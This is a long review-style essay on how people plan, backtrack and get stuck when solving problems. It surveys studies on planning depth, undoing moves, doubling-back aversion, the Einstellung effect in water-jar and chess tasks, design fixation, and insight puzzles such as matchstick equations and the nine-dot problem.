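The finding that depth increases with expertise is more reliable than the estimated depth itself. The model fits best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players say they look ahead. One reason is that the model often keeps searching after further search has stopped affecting its choice. When the researchers added a rule for stopping earlier, the estimated depth fell. It is impossible to tell from people's choices exactly when the search should stop, but depth increased with expertise under a range of stopping rules.

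### Adjusting depth to the problem

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people look equally far ahead in every problem. Participants played a puzzle on mobile phones in which they drew a path through a grid to collect up to eight gems without visiting any point twice. They had 60 seconds per puzzle and could retrace the path to undo it. The analysis covered 65 people who had tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

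Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others. The researchers wrote a planner that finds the shortest path to the next *n* gems, follows it, and plans again. They defined a puzzle's depth as the smallest *n* with which this planner could solve it. They then compared what people did before their first backtrack with eight versions of the planner, with *n* from one to eight. At each level of difficulty, the version that most often fit best had the smallest *n* needed to solve the puzzles.

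Eluchans and colleagues conclude that people adjust how far they plan to what the puzzle requires, but they don't claim that people use their planner. They compared people with planners only by the number of gems collected before first going back. A person who collects every gem in one attempt therefore looks like any planner that reliably solves the puzzle, however the person found the route. Planners that sometimes move at random fitted people's behaviour better, but among these, planning to the minimum depth no longer fitted reliably better than always planning eight gems ahead. People may therefore have planned as far as they could every time and made more mistakes on the harder puzzles.

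People may also have avoided dead ends without planning further ahead. Among points that a solution could skip, they preferred those with many onward connections, even when a shorter route was available. This leaves more ways to continue, and a person can do it by looking at the grid around the next few points.

Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, observed more of the search itself. They showed each of 915 online participants a position in a game like noughts and crosses and asked for a move that would force a win. People could try out moves for both sides on a practice board before answering. An efficient computer search needed between 49 and 97,098 moves, depending on the position, but people tried only about 21 to 40 on average, with no clear relation to difficulty. As the positions became harder, people's success rate fell by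 a factor of two or three, while the computer's work grew roughly 2,000-fold.

People did this partly by focusing on winning lines that ran through the last piece they had placed. In simulations, this narrow focus usually worked better than a wider one, but it made people more likely to miss the opponent's winning moves. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that paid online workers may simply have wanted to finish quickly. Their result doesn't directly contradict the gem study, because 30 practice moves could be one long sequence or ten short ones.

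### When another thought is worth its cost

Resource-rational theories try to explain these limits on planning. They treat thinking as something that costs time and effort, and suppose that people think further when it is likely to improve their decision enough to justify the cost:

value of another thought = expected value of the chosen plan after thinking − value of the best plan now − cost of thinking

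Suppose a person's best plan so far is worth 10 points, and examining another plan subtracts 1 point. There is a 30 percent chance that the other plan turns out to be worth 14 points. Otherwise the person keeps the first plan. The expected result before the subtraction is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.2, a gain of 1.2 points, so examining the other plan is worthwhile because the gain is more than 1 point. If the chance is only 20 percent, the gain is 0.8 points, and the person should act on the first plan right away.

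Thinking has value in this calculation only if it could change the choice. If the favoured plan is worth 10 on average, examining an alternative that can't be worth more than 9 gains nothing, however uncertain its value is. But checking the favoured plan itself can help. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth 16 or 4, and the second-best plan is worth 9. A person who finds that the favoured plan is worth only 4 will switch to the second, so checking raises the expected result from 10 to 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 9 = 12.5.

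In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019), Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati apply this idea to each step of a search. Their simulated planner looks a few steps ahead, then uses past experience to estimate how good the resulting position is. Searching another step can reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. The planner extends whichever line has the most valuable next step, and acts when no step is worth more than the reward it could normally earn in the time that step takes. A planner should therefore deliberate less in an environment where it normally earns reward faster.

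The formula also explains why planning eventually stops. Suppose each step ahead reduces the importance of a reward by a factor of 0.9. If past experience leaves an uncertainty of 10 points about the value of a position, that uncertainty counts for 8.1 points if the position is two steps ahead and about 3.5 if it is ten, so searching further becomes less and less likely to change the decision. Calculating the value of a thought also takes thinking, so it has to take less effort than the thought itself. Sezener and colleagues argue that it does, because the calculation uses only estimates the planner already has.

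Experimenters can test such theories more directly by hiding the information people need. In one series of experiments, people planned a three-move route for a spider through a web. They had to click on a position to see its reward, which was −10, −5, 5 or 10, and wait three seconds after each click. At first they could click only on positions next to the start or next to one they had already uncovered. On average, 81.5 percent of their clicks extended one of the routes that then looked best, compared with 51.7 percent for random clicking. People tended to stop clicking when the best route was well ahead of the next best, as the theory predicts, but they responded to this difference less strongly than they should have.

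When the experimenters moved the large rewards and losses, people changed how they searched. They tended to compare the starts of several routes when the extreme values were at the first positions, but followed one route to its end before trying another when those values were at the ends. So people don't have a single fixed search order, at least when they have to click to uncover each reward. Having to click and wait three seconds may encourage people to choose more carefully than they do when they think privately.

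Kuperwajs and colleagues describe similar evidence from outside the laboratory. In an analysis of 12.5 million online chess games, players spent more time on positions where a deeper search would improve their move more, and stronger players did this more than weaker ones.

The loss experiment by Huys and colleagues is harder to explain this way. In the spider task, a person who finds a loss doesn't know what comes next, so abandoning the route often makes sense. But Huys's participants had learned the rewards, and some still neglected a gain of 140 behind a loss of 70. Sezener and colleagues report that their simulations reproduce the tendency to search in more rewarding directions. Even so, Huys's participants didn't become less likely to stop at large losses when stopping led to worse results, which suggests that people sometimes apply a shortcut where it no longer helps.

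### Returning to a rejected branch

Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, studied what happens when later evidence casts doubt on an earlier choice. A ball enters an H-shaped maze at the crossbar, becomes invisible, and rolls left or right and then up or down to one of four exits. People hear a click when it enters the crossbar, another when it makes its second turn, and a third when it reaches an exit. They know how long each arm is and how fast the ball moves, so they can work out its path from the intervals between clicks.

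Suppose the ball would take 0.5 seconds to cross the left half of the crossbar and 0.75 seconds to cross the right. The ball goes right, but the listener misjudges the 0.75 seconds as 0.6 and guesses left. The next interval seems to last about 0.87 seconds. Both exits on the left are 0.625 seconds away, so neither fits well. On the right, one exit is 0.375 seconds away, but the other is 0.875 seconds away and fits closely, so the listener has good reason to switch to the right.

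The researchers compared four models of what people do:

- weigh all four routes together
- choose a side after the first interval and stay with it
- wait for the second interval before choosing a side
- choose a side early, but reconsider the other if neither exit fits well

The last model fitted the choices of 47 people best on average. Eye movements were also consistent with it, although the researchers could record them from only four people. These four usually looked towards one side early in a trial, and later looked across to the other side more often when their first look had been wrong.

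People may choose a side because they can't follow all four routes at once. In MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems* (2025), senior researcher Mehrdad Jazayeri compares following all four to having four conversations at the same time. In a follow-up task, people had to track four invisible balls, and they did much worse than they would have if their sense of timing were the only limit.

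Reconsidering is different because people have to remember the intervals. In another follow-up, people heard the clicks before they saw part of the maze, and their judgements became less accurate. The same people then did a task that showed half the maze and let them reveal the other half after hearing the clicks. When the correct exit was on the hidden side, people who had done better on the earlier memory task were more likely to reveal that side.

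This supports the idea that people go back more when they can rely on their memory. But the relationship was modest, as memory performance accounted for about 17.5 percent of the variation between people. The result also comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show that improving someone's memory would make them reconsider more often. In artificial neural networks, where Ramadan and colleagues could control memory directly, making memory less reliable did reduce the number of switches.

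The researchers call this revising an earlier decision, but it is close to backtracking as defined here. A person who switches from left to right returns to the first choice and must also discard the exit they had considered on the left, keeping only their memory of the intervals. They cannot change the first choice and keep the second, because each side has its own exits.

### Working back from a goal

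People can often change one part of an everyday plan and keep the rest. MIT gives the example of going out for coffee, which involves leaving the building, getting to the café and buying the coffee. If the lift is broken, a person can take the stairs without changing the rest of the plan.

Computer scientists represent such plans with AND/OR trees, which divide a goal into smaller goals. At an AND point, the person must achieve all of the smaller goals, and at an OR point, any one is enough. Getting coffee is an AND point with three parts, and leaving the building is an OR point because either the lift or the stairs will do. A simple backtracking program that chose the lift first and the café second would have to discard its choice of café before changing its choice of lift. Someone using an AND/OR tree can see that the two choices are separate and keep the café, so search through such a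 tree can look just like revision.

Games have the same structure. To force a win, a player needs one good move on their own turn (an OR point) but an answer to every reply the opponent could make (an AND point). The players Amir and colleagues studied made a serious mistake at AND points when they overlooked an opponent's winning reply.

People can also reason backwards by looking at the end of a plan first. In a version of the spider task where people could click anywhere and the largest rewards were at the ends, they most often began by uncovering the final positions. Otherwise they preferred to work forwards from the start, even when another order would have been just as useful.

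How people divide up a problem affects how far ahead they seem to look. Wise, Emery and Radulescu (2024), in *Naturalistic reinforcement learning*, review the idea that people plan with a simplified version of a problem, keeping mainly the details that could change what they should do. Someone driving across a city might think about three main roads and ignore hundreds of side streets. Their plan is three steps deep if each road counts as a step, but much deeper if each junction does. This makes planning depths hard to compare across tasks, since one study may count gems and another moves in a game.

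### Other explanations for the same choices

A search model can fit well even if people don't search the way it does. In *Approximate planning in spatial search*, Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a hidden exit in a maze in as few steps as possible. People didn't always take the route with the shortest expected distance, and a model with a limited planning horizon best explained these departures. But the researchers could not rule out that people also misjudged the number of hidden squares or the chance of finding the exit in each room. They represented the limited horizon by giving later steps less weight, so their model would also fit a person who looked all the way ahead but cared less about later steps.

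People may make some foresighted choices without searching step by step. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the successor representation, in which a person learns from experience how often one situation eventually leads to others. The person can then combine these expectations with the current rewards to choose well without imagining each move. This is a plausible alternative to search in tasks that people repeat many times, but much less so in the gem puzzles, where people never saw the same grid twice.

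The studies described here mostly compared search models with other search models or with simple rules. None reports testing a model that drafts a complete plan and then repairs it. In the gem puzzle, for example, a person might picture a rough route through all the gems, notice that it crosses itself, and change only that stretch before touching the screen. Their first moves could look like the result of a deep search. The parts of a plan that people kept after a mistake would better show which method they used, but the gem study's comparison with planners left out everything people did after their first backtrack.

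## Tasks in which people can undo their moves

In most planning tasks, every choice is final, so the data don't show when people change their minds. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that planning is an internal process that nobody can observe directly. But when players can undo moves, researchers can record when they do it, how far back they go, and what they try next.

### Building roads with and without undo

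People undo their choices when they delete a sentence or turn back on a hike. In *Undoing in human planning*, Kim, Bao and colleagues (2022) noted that planning experiments did not include this. They gave people a map of dots and a limited length of road. Players connected the dots one at a time and tried to reach as many as possible before the road ran out. On some trials, they could also take back as many moves as they liked.

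Suppose one town lies 2 kilometres west of the start, four more lie 3, 4, 5 and 6 kilometres east, and the player has 7 kilometres of road. A player who goes to the nearest town first uses 2 kilometres, and the other 5 are just enough to reach the first eastern town from there, which connects two towns in total. Going east straight away would have connected four, so the first road was an error. The player can correct it only if undo is allowed, by taking back both roads and going east.

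People did better when they could undo moves, and they undid more often after errors than after correct moves. They also differed greatly in how often they undid moves, so the average does not describe individual players well.

A later study, *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making* (2025), used the same kind of task and explains more fully how undo helps. When people could reverse their decisions, they planned less thoroughly at first, then improved their routes step by step through reversals. They finished with better results than when every road was final.

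Planning less at first is sensible if people can undo mistakes without penalty, because thinking longer before a move then helps less. The gem puzzle in the previous section also let players retrace their path, so its results may understate how far ahead the same people would look if they couldn't go back.

The timing of the reversals is stronger evidence that people were responding to their own mistakes than the better final results are, since even a player who built roads at random could improve by trying several routes and keeping the best one. Reversals mostly corrected errors, and did so more precisely when the errors were larger. A precise correction removes the bad road and everything built after it, but nothing built before it. The bad road is probably easier to find when the error is large.

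People sometimes went back without being sure they had made an error. They were also more likely to go back under conditions that may make people expect errors. The researchers suggest that people go back when they are unsure whether they are on the right track, and that they are unsure about both the roads already on the map and the roads they have yet to add.

### Trying out a whole route

Kim and colleagues conclude that people use undo both to repair errors and to explore, building a route to see where it leads and then taking it back to try another. They also suggest that people are better at judging a route after playing it out in full.

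In the example, a player who has just built the western road can only guess how many towns the remaining 5 kilometres will reach, but once they have used up those kilometres, they can count the towns. Complete drafts helped the repair programs of Minton and colleagues for much the same reason.

A player who builds a complete route before changing it has something much like a draft. Players tended to pause for a long time before a series of undos. They may have used the pause to look over the finished route and decide how much of it to undo, or they may have needed that time to notice that something was wrong.

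The task resembles drafting, but undo works differently. If each undo removes only the latest road, a player who wants to change the second road of a six-road route has to remove the last five, even if they mean to rebuild the other four just as they were.

So the tool can make revision look like backtracking. If players could instead drag one road to a different town and leave the others alone, the same thoughts would look like revision in the record. The moves players make after the undos are more informative. Players who quickly rebuild most of the old route probably kept it in mind, even though it disappeared from the screen.

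### Restarting and giving up in Rush Hour

Rush Hour is a sliding puzzle on a 6-by-6 board crowded with cars. Each car moves only forwards and backwards, and the player has to clear a path for one car to reach the exit. In *Predicting human decisions in a sequential planning puzzle with a large state space* (Li, Bnaya and Ma, 2019), 86 people played the puzzle and could move a car, restart the puzzle or give up at any point.

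A computer can work out how many moves any position is from a solution. Li and colleagues counted a move as correct if it reduced this distance. People were more likely to make an error, restart or give up when the solution was further away, when the cars had more room to move, and when their previous move had been an error.

Distance from the solution and room to move both increase the number of sequences a player might have to consider, so Li and colleagues regard the effects of both as consistent with tree search. But a player who doesn't search at all could also find a distant solution harder to reach, make more mistakes and lose patience.

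Restarting also sets a player back less when they are far from a solution. Suppose the puzzle takes 9 moves from its first position. Restarting saves 3 moves for a player who is 12 moves from the solution, but adds 5 for a player who is only 4 moves away. Players don't know these distances, but someone with a rough sense of their progress would restart more often when it helps.

A Rush Hour player can also take back a single move by sliding the car back. Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues (2024), in *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems*, counted how often people did this. Their 42 participants attempted an average of 52 puzzles each and went through nearly 47,000 board positions in total, or roughly 21 per attempt, although the puzzles could be solved in 5 to 14 moves. People reversed their last move less often as they got closer to the solution. They also made fewer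 mistakes there, even though a larger share of the available moves were mistakes.

Some of these reversals may not be corrections of mistakes the player noticed, because the researchers' model also includes random moves. In the model, the player reasons backwards through an AND/OR tree, from freeing the target car to moving the cars in its way. At each subgoal there is about a 7 percent chance, for the average participant, that the player stops reasoning and makes a random move.

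This model chooses each move from the current position alone, with no memory of the previous move. It reverses a move only when it happens to choose the opposite one, yet its reversals become rarer near the solution, as people's do. People who slide a car back may therefore have lost track of what they were doing rather than recognised an error. Olieslagers and colleagues think people probably do follow one train of thought over several moves, which the model leaves out. *A computational model of backward reasoning in human problem solving* later fitted a model of the same kind to Rush Hour and another puzzle, the Tower of London, and found that it captured the main trends where alternative models did not.

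Reversals are easier to interpret in the road-building task than in Rush Hour. In the road-building task, undoing is a separate action from choosing another road, while a Rush Hour player reverses by making an ordinary move that happens to lead backwards.

### Going back only when the failure is visible

People can't correct an error until they suspect one. Eluchans (2024), in *Exploring Human Planning Strategies in the ThinkAhead Task*, studied this with a laboratory version of the gem puzzle. Because the path can't visit any point twice, a wrong turn can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player reaches a dead end. Eluchans counted the steps between that wrong turn and the point where the player started to go back.

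Some players went back at once, but many kept extending a path that could no longer succeed. Eluchans then sorted the returns by what the player was facing when they turned back:

| Situation when the player went back | Share of returns |
|---|---|
| The puzzle was still solvable | 16% |
| The puzzle was unsolvable, with no obvious sign of it | 17% |
| Two gems each lay in a dead end, so the path could end at only one of them | 9% |
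| The path had only one way to continue, which would soon cut off some gems | 14% |
| Any next move would cut the grid in two, with gems on both sides | 15% |
| The path had already cut the grid in two, with gems on both sides | 11% |
| The player could not reach any remaining gem | 19% |

In the last three situations, players could see the failure on the screen without planning ahead. These situations accounted for 45 percent of all returns, and a little over half of the returns from puzzles that had become unsolvable. Eluchans concludes that people mostly wait for a visible sign of failure instead of constantly checking their plans.

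Some returns may also have come from players checking their plans. In about 40 percent of returns, the puzzle was unsolvable but the player had no such plain sign, and a player who went back from a solvable puzzle may have checked the plan and misjudged it. Eluchans acknowledges that players might go back for reasons other than their current situation, and that the data include corrections of mouse slips, which don't involve a change of plan.

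Road-building gives players even fewer warnings of a mistake. A road to the wrong town looks like any other road, and players see no sign of a problem until they run short. This may be another reason people complete routes before undoing them.

### Avoiding the way back

People don't always go back when they notice an error. In four studies with 2,524 adults in the United States, Cho and Critcher (*Doubling-Back Aversion*, 2025) found that people often choose a less efficient way to reach a goal when the better way would undo some of their progress.

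In one study, students had to walk through a virtual world to get from an unrelated experiment to the next one. At first there seemed to be only one way to go, but then they came to a map showing a short route and a long one. For some students, the short route meant retracing their steps, and about 57 percent of that group took the long one instead.

The second study used words instead of distances. People had to think of 40 words beginning with G, and after 10 words they could switch to T, which begins more English words. The researchers offered this choice in two ways:

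| | Switching as continuing | Switching as starting over |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the first 10 words | They still counted | The researchers would throw them out |
| What remained after a switch | The rest of the same task | A new task, all of it still to do |
| Words still to find | 30 | 30 |
| People who switched | About 75% | About 25% |

The remaining work was the same in both groups. If a G word takes 10 seconds and a T word takes 6, the remaining 30 words take 300 seconds with G and 180 with T, however the first 10 words are described. In *The Cost of Efficiency*, an Association for Psychological Science interview with both researchers, Critcher recalls that the effect was so large he suspected a coding mistake. They checked the data repeatedly and found none.

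When asked, people correctly estimated that finding 30 T words would be quicker than finding 30 more G words. They still avoided switching because it made the work they had done feel wasted and the work ahead feel like more of a burden.

Cho and Critcher separated two parts of the experience of doubling back, the deletion of earlier progress and the increase in the share of the task that remains. For example, someone who was a quarter of the way through goes from having 75 percent of the task left to having 100 percent left. Each part made people more reluctant to switch, even without the other.

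Part of the effect in the word study might be reasonable. People who hoped their first 10 answers would be useful to the researchers had something real to lose when they heard that those answers would be discarded. The walking study is harder to explain this way, because nobody benefits from steps in a virtual corridor.

### How this differs from sunk costs and the status quo

The best-known mistake about past effort is the sunk-cost fallacy. A cost is sunk when nobody can recover it, such as the price of a ticket or the hours spent waiting for a flight. People commit the fallacy when they continue something because of what they have already put into it, even though the future benefits no longer justify the future costs. An investor may keep paying into a failing company to avoid admitting that the earlier money is gone.

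People who commit the sunk-cost fallacy hold on to a goal they should give up, while people who avoid doubling back hold on to a poor way of reaching a worthwhile goal. A Rush Hour player who won't give up on a hopeless puzzle because of the time they have spent on it may be committing the fallacy. A player who wants to finish but won't restart when that would be quicker is avoiding doubling back. Critcher argues that the second mistake should be easier to avoid, because people who double back still get what they were working towards.

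The word study also shows that the amount of past effort can't be the whole explanation. Both groups had found 10 G words when they chose, so they had spent about the same effort. They differed in whether switching would waste that effort.

Status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are, doesn't explain the difference either. Everyone had started with G, so keeping G was the status quo for both groups. When the researchers described the switch as continuing, about three quarters of people were willing to leave G. The bias might help explain why the rest stayed with G, but not why so many more people stayed when switching meant starting over.

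### Why people use undo but avoid doubling back

Going back helped the road-building players, while most people in the virtual world took a longer route to avoid going back. These results conflict less than they seem to, because people who improve with undo may still use it less than they should. The average result doesn't show how many errors they left uncorrected. And more than four in ten people in the virtual world did turn back.

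One difference between the tasks is what people give up by going back. Players in the road-building task could undo moves freely and try again with the same budget. In the example with the five towns, if each undo used up 1 kilometre of road, taking back two roads would leave 5 kilometres instead of 7. That would still be enough to reach three towns in the east, which is better than two. At 2 kilometres per undo, only 3 would be left, enough for one town, and the player should keep the original route. Walking back takes effort, but in the virtual world it was still the shorter way, so that effort can't fully explain why people refused.

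In their review of research on changes of mind, Stone, Mattingley and Rangelov (2022) write that changing one's mind often corrects an error but can take time and energy and have psychological drawbacks. Cho and Critcher's results are mostly about the psychological drawbacks, since people avoided going back even when they knew it would save time.

The description of the choice also matters. An undo button presents going back as a normal part of the game, and the player's score depends on the final route. In the word study, three times as many people switched when the researchers presented the switch as a continuation, although the remaining work was the same. Players might undo their roads much less often if they saw the warning "You are about to delete your progress," even if the button did the same thing.

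The tasks also differ in whether people have to find their own errors. Players in the road-building game do, and they are probably more likely to notice the larger ones. Cho and Critcher showed people the better route or told them about the easier letter. People may fail to backtrack because they don't notice an error or because they refuse to act on it. A reminder to check the plan might help a player in the gem puzzle, but it would do little for someone in the virtual world who has already seen the map.

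Whether people caused the problem themselves might also affect their willingness to go back. In Cho and Critcher's studies, the experimenters caused it by choosing the letter G and hiding the shortcut. In the interview, Critcher expects people to find doubling back even harder in everyday life, where it often means admitting their own mistake. The road-building players did correct their own errors, so being at fault doesn't always stop people from going back, at least when nobody is watching and undoing a move has no penalty. Neither set of studies compared people's own mistakes with problems that someone else had caused.

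According to *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016), a review of earlier research, people expect the chance to reverse a decision to improve their decision-making, but they end up less satisfied with reversible decisions and regret them more. This is compatible with the road-building results, which measure the quality of the route, not the player's satisfaction with it.

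Reluctance to discard work could also affect whether people revise or restart. Cho says in the interview that she sometimes polishes writing she is unhappy with when it would be easier to delete a paragraph or two and rewrite them from scratch. She may simply dislike throwing the paragraph away, but an observer might take the polishing as evidence that she thinks by revising. An experimenter could test this by saving the old paragraph where the writer can get it back. If she then became more willing to start afresh, her earlier preference for repairing the draft would have had more to do with the fear of losing work than with how she thinks.

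## Puzzles designed to make people get stuck

Some people see a better route but refuse it because it means doubling back, while others never find it because they are focused on a familiar approach. Psychologists study the second problem with puzzles whose obvious approach is slow or fails, and observe whether people abandon it.

### Fixation on a practised method

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water using three jars without markings. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the solver needs exactly 100. The solver can fill the 127-unit jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice, leaving 100. The same method solves every practice problem.

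Then the problems change without warning. If the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20, the practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is much quicker. A later version of the test, in *Mind the Trap*, also includes a problem with jars of 14, 39 and 8 units and a target of 6. Here the practised method gives 9, and the solver has to find 14 − 8. Most of Luchins's participants kept using the practised method when a shorter one was available. When the practised method failed, many said the problem had no solution, although people who had not practised solved it quickly.

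Keeping the long method while it works isn't clearly a mistake, since looking for a shortcut takes time and there may not be one. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* distinguishes optional switches, where the old method still works, from forced ones, where it has stopped working. Forced switches are better evidence that practice can block other ideas.

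Luchins thought that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this with 81 students:

| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both early problems where either worked | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
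| Solved the problem where only the short method worked | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both later problems where either worked | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

One practice problem made most students overlook the shortcut at first, but nearly all of them found it once the long method failed. After 40 practice problems, fewer than half found it even when the long method failed. The groups averaged only 13 or 14 students, so the individual percentages are rough. The students who did 40 problems may also have been tired, although they solved 98 percent of them and were still getting faster.

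### Experts who think they are looking elsewhere

Experts have practised on far more than 40 problems. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, summarises experiments from 2008 in which chess experts looked for the shortest checkmate in a position that contained two. One was a well-known five-move pattern called a smothered mate, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. All the players soon saw the five-move mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the International Masters found the three-move mate, as did 18 percent of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the lowest-ranked of the three groups.

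The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Every player who had missed the three-move mate now found it, so the familiar solution had been the obstacle. To measure its effect, the researchers gave the changed position to weaker players, and 63 percent of those three standard deviations below the International Masters solved it. The International Masters had done about as well with the familiar mate on the board, although they would almost never lose to these players.

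A second experiment recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Those who saw the original position said they were looking for alternatives, but they looked mostly at the squares involved in the smothered mate. A think-aloud transcript would have recorded a search for other solutions, although their eye movements suggest they hardly searched.

The distraction also continued after the position was changed. Players who had seen the original first took an average of 78 seconds to solve the changed version, compared with 37 seconds for equally skilled players who had not.

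A familiar idea is easier to abandon when it clearly fails than when it works tolerably well. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, used positions where the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided the move, and they looked less and less at the squares connected with it. This fits the gem puzzle, where players often went back only once they could see that their path had failed.

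Some people leave a working method anyway. Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022), in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, gave 60 students a version with five jars. In one problem, students had to measure 14 units using jars of 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41, either by the practised method (79 − 24 − 41) or by a shortcut (79 − 65). While still using the practised method, students who later found the shortcut looked more at the jars that method didn't need than students who didn't find it. The two groups did not differ at the start, so the difference developed during the task. The study doesn't show that looking at the other jars led to the discovery, since students who already suspected a shortcut would also have looked at them.

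### Designers who copy an example

A finished example can have a similar effect. Jansson and Smith published the first experiments on what they called design fixation in 1991. *Design fixation a cognitive model* recounts that they asked engineering students and practising engineers for as many designs as possible for products such as a bicycle rack and a measuring device for blind cooks. Some participants also saw a drawing of one possible solution, supposedly to show them how to present their answers. Those participants reproduced more of the drawing's features, including its faults. The instructions for designing a spill-proof coffee cup ruled out straws, but people who saw an example with a straw still tended to include one.

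Later researchers often counted ideas instead, and treated a lower count as a sign of fixation. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) offer another explanation for a lower count. People who see a detailed sketch may think they should produce equally detailed sketches, which takes time. In two of the three studies they reanalysed, people without an example produced more ideas, but more of those ideas were text only, while people with an example worked theirs out more fully.

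Copied features are better evidence, but only if there is a comparison group. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* raises the possibility that designers reproduce an example because they would probably have thought of it anyway. If so, people who never saw the example should produce it about as often.

An engineer who starts from the example and changes parts of it is revising someone else's draft. A drawback of revising is that whatever the engineer doesn't question stays in, including the example's faults.

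### Dropping an assumption

People typically get stuck on an insight problem, and if they find the answer, they see it suddenly. According to Ohlsson's theory of representational change, they get stuck because past experience leads them to make an assumption that excludes the solution from the possibilities they consider, so they need to drop that assumption.

Knoblich and colleagues tested this with false equations made of matchsticks in Roman numerals. The solver has to make each equation true by moving one stick:

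| False equation | Solution | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| IV = III + III | VI = III + III | Move the upright stick from the left of the V to the right |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Slide one stick of the X to make a V |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | Turn the upright stick of the plus sign to make an equals sign |

In all three, the solver has to set aside a rule from school algebra. The first two break the rule that a number can't change on its own. The third requires changing the plus sign and accepting an equation that doesn't calculate anything. The theory predicts that this is harder because the assumptions it breaks affect more of the equation.

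The second problem has the same solution as the first but should also be harder, because people easily see IV as an I and a V but see X as a single shape, and a slanted stick means nothing by itself. Knoblich and colleagues call splitting such familiar units chunk decomposition. Across four experiments, both the relative difficulty of the problems and the way solving one helped with others agreed with the theory.

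In a 2005 study by Reverberi and colleagues, 82 percent of patients with damage to the lateral frontal cortex, a brain region involved in controlling thought, solved the hardest matchstick problems, compared with 43 percent of healthy people. This suggests that the region normally helps to exclude unlikely moves before people consider them. If the problems were hard because people had to search through many moves, the patients should have done worse.

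### Falling behind the progress required

Representational change explains what stuck people need to change, but explains less about when they will give up on their first approach. In 2001, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle proposed that people choose moves that seem to bring them closest to the goal, and check whether they are progressing fast enough to reach it. According to this progress-monitoring theory, people look for a different approach when they fall behind.

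Their main example was the nine-dot puzzle, in which nine dots form a three-by-three square and the solver has to connect them with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people draw around the edge of the square, which always leaves the middle dot unconnected. In one solution, the first line runs up the left column and past the top, and the second runs diagonally down through the top-middle and right-middle dots to a point beyond the bottom-right corner. The third runs back along the bottom row, and the fourth goes diagonally up through the centre.

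After each line, the solver can divide the remaining dots by the remaining lines to see how many dots each line must cover on average:

| Line | Dots left before it | Dots needed per line | New dots covered around the edge | New dots covered by the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The two approaches make the same progress until the last line, so someone drawing around the edge has no reason to switch during the first three lines unless they look far enough ahead to see that the fourth won't solve the puzzle. On this theory, planning further ahead helps people leave a failing approach sooner, even if they still have to find a better one.

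### Experiments that separate the explanations

Very few people solve the nine-dot puzzle unaided within a few minutes, and in some experiments nobody does. In 1981 Weisberg and Alba told people that they had to draw outside the square, and only about a fifth to a quarter then solved it. This suggests that the mistaken belief that the lines must stay inside the square is not the whole difficulty.

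This counts against the simplest form of representational change. Dropping the assumption makes the solution possible, but it also adds many useless lines to the problem space. Supporters of the theory can answer that people also make other assumptions, such as that every turn must fall on a dot. Kershaw and Ohlsson argued in 2004 that the puzzle is hard for several reasons.

Ormerod, MacGregor and Chronicle tested progress monitoring more directly in 2002 with an eight-coin puzzle. People had to move only two coins so that each coin touched exactly three others, which requires stacking coins. They did better when the starting layout offered no move without stacking that seemed to bring them closer to the solution. Every layout required the same new idea, so representational change alone doesn't explain why some were easier.

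Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich found evidence in the other direction using matchstick equations that needed two moves. They varied how well simple rules for making progress worked and how much solvers had to change their representation of the problem. The amount of change strongly affected how many people solved a problem, while the usefulness of the rules had very little effect.

The results may differ because the puzzles are difficult for different reasons. The coin layouts varied how soon people had reason to abandon flat moves, while the matchstick problems varied how unusual the solution was. The theories are compatible if people leave an approach because they fail to make progress, and their assumptions determine what they can find next. Öllinger and colleagues propose a similar model, in which people need the right representation before rules for choosing moves can help.

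### Search among representations

*In Search of Insight* (Kaplan and Simon, 1990) treated restructuring as a kind of search. In its puzzle, two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and people must work out whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62.

Most people start placing dominoes and keep failing. One graduate student spent 18 hours on the puzzle without solving it. The solution is to consider the colours of the squares. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement of dominoes can cover them all.

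Kaplan and Simon gave some people a board of blank squares and others a board with the words "bread" and "butter" in place of the colours. People with the words solved the puzzle faster because the words drew attention to the pairing. People also did better if they noticed what stayed the same each time they failed, such as the colour of the two squares left over. Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a useful way to describe the problem, and that noticing what stays the same narrows this search.

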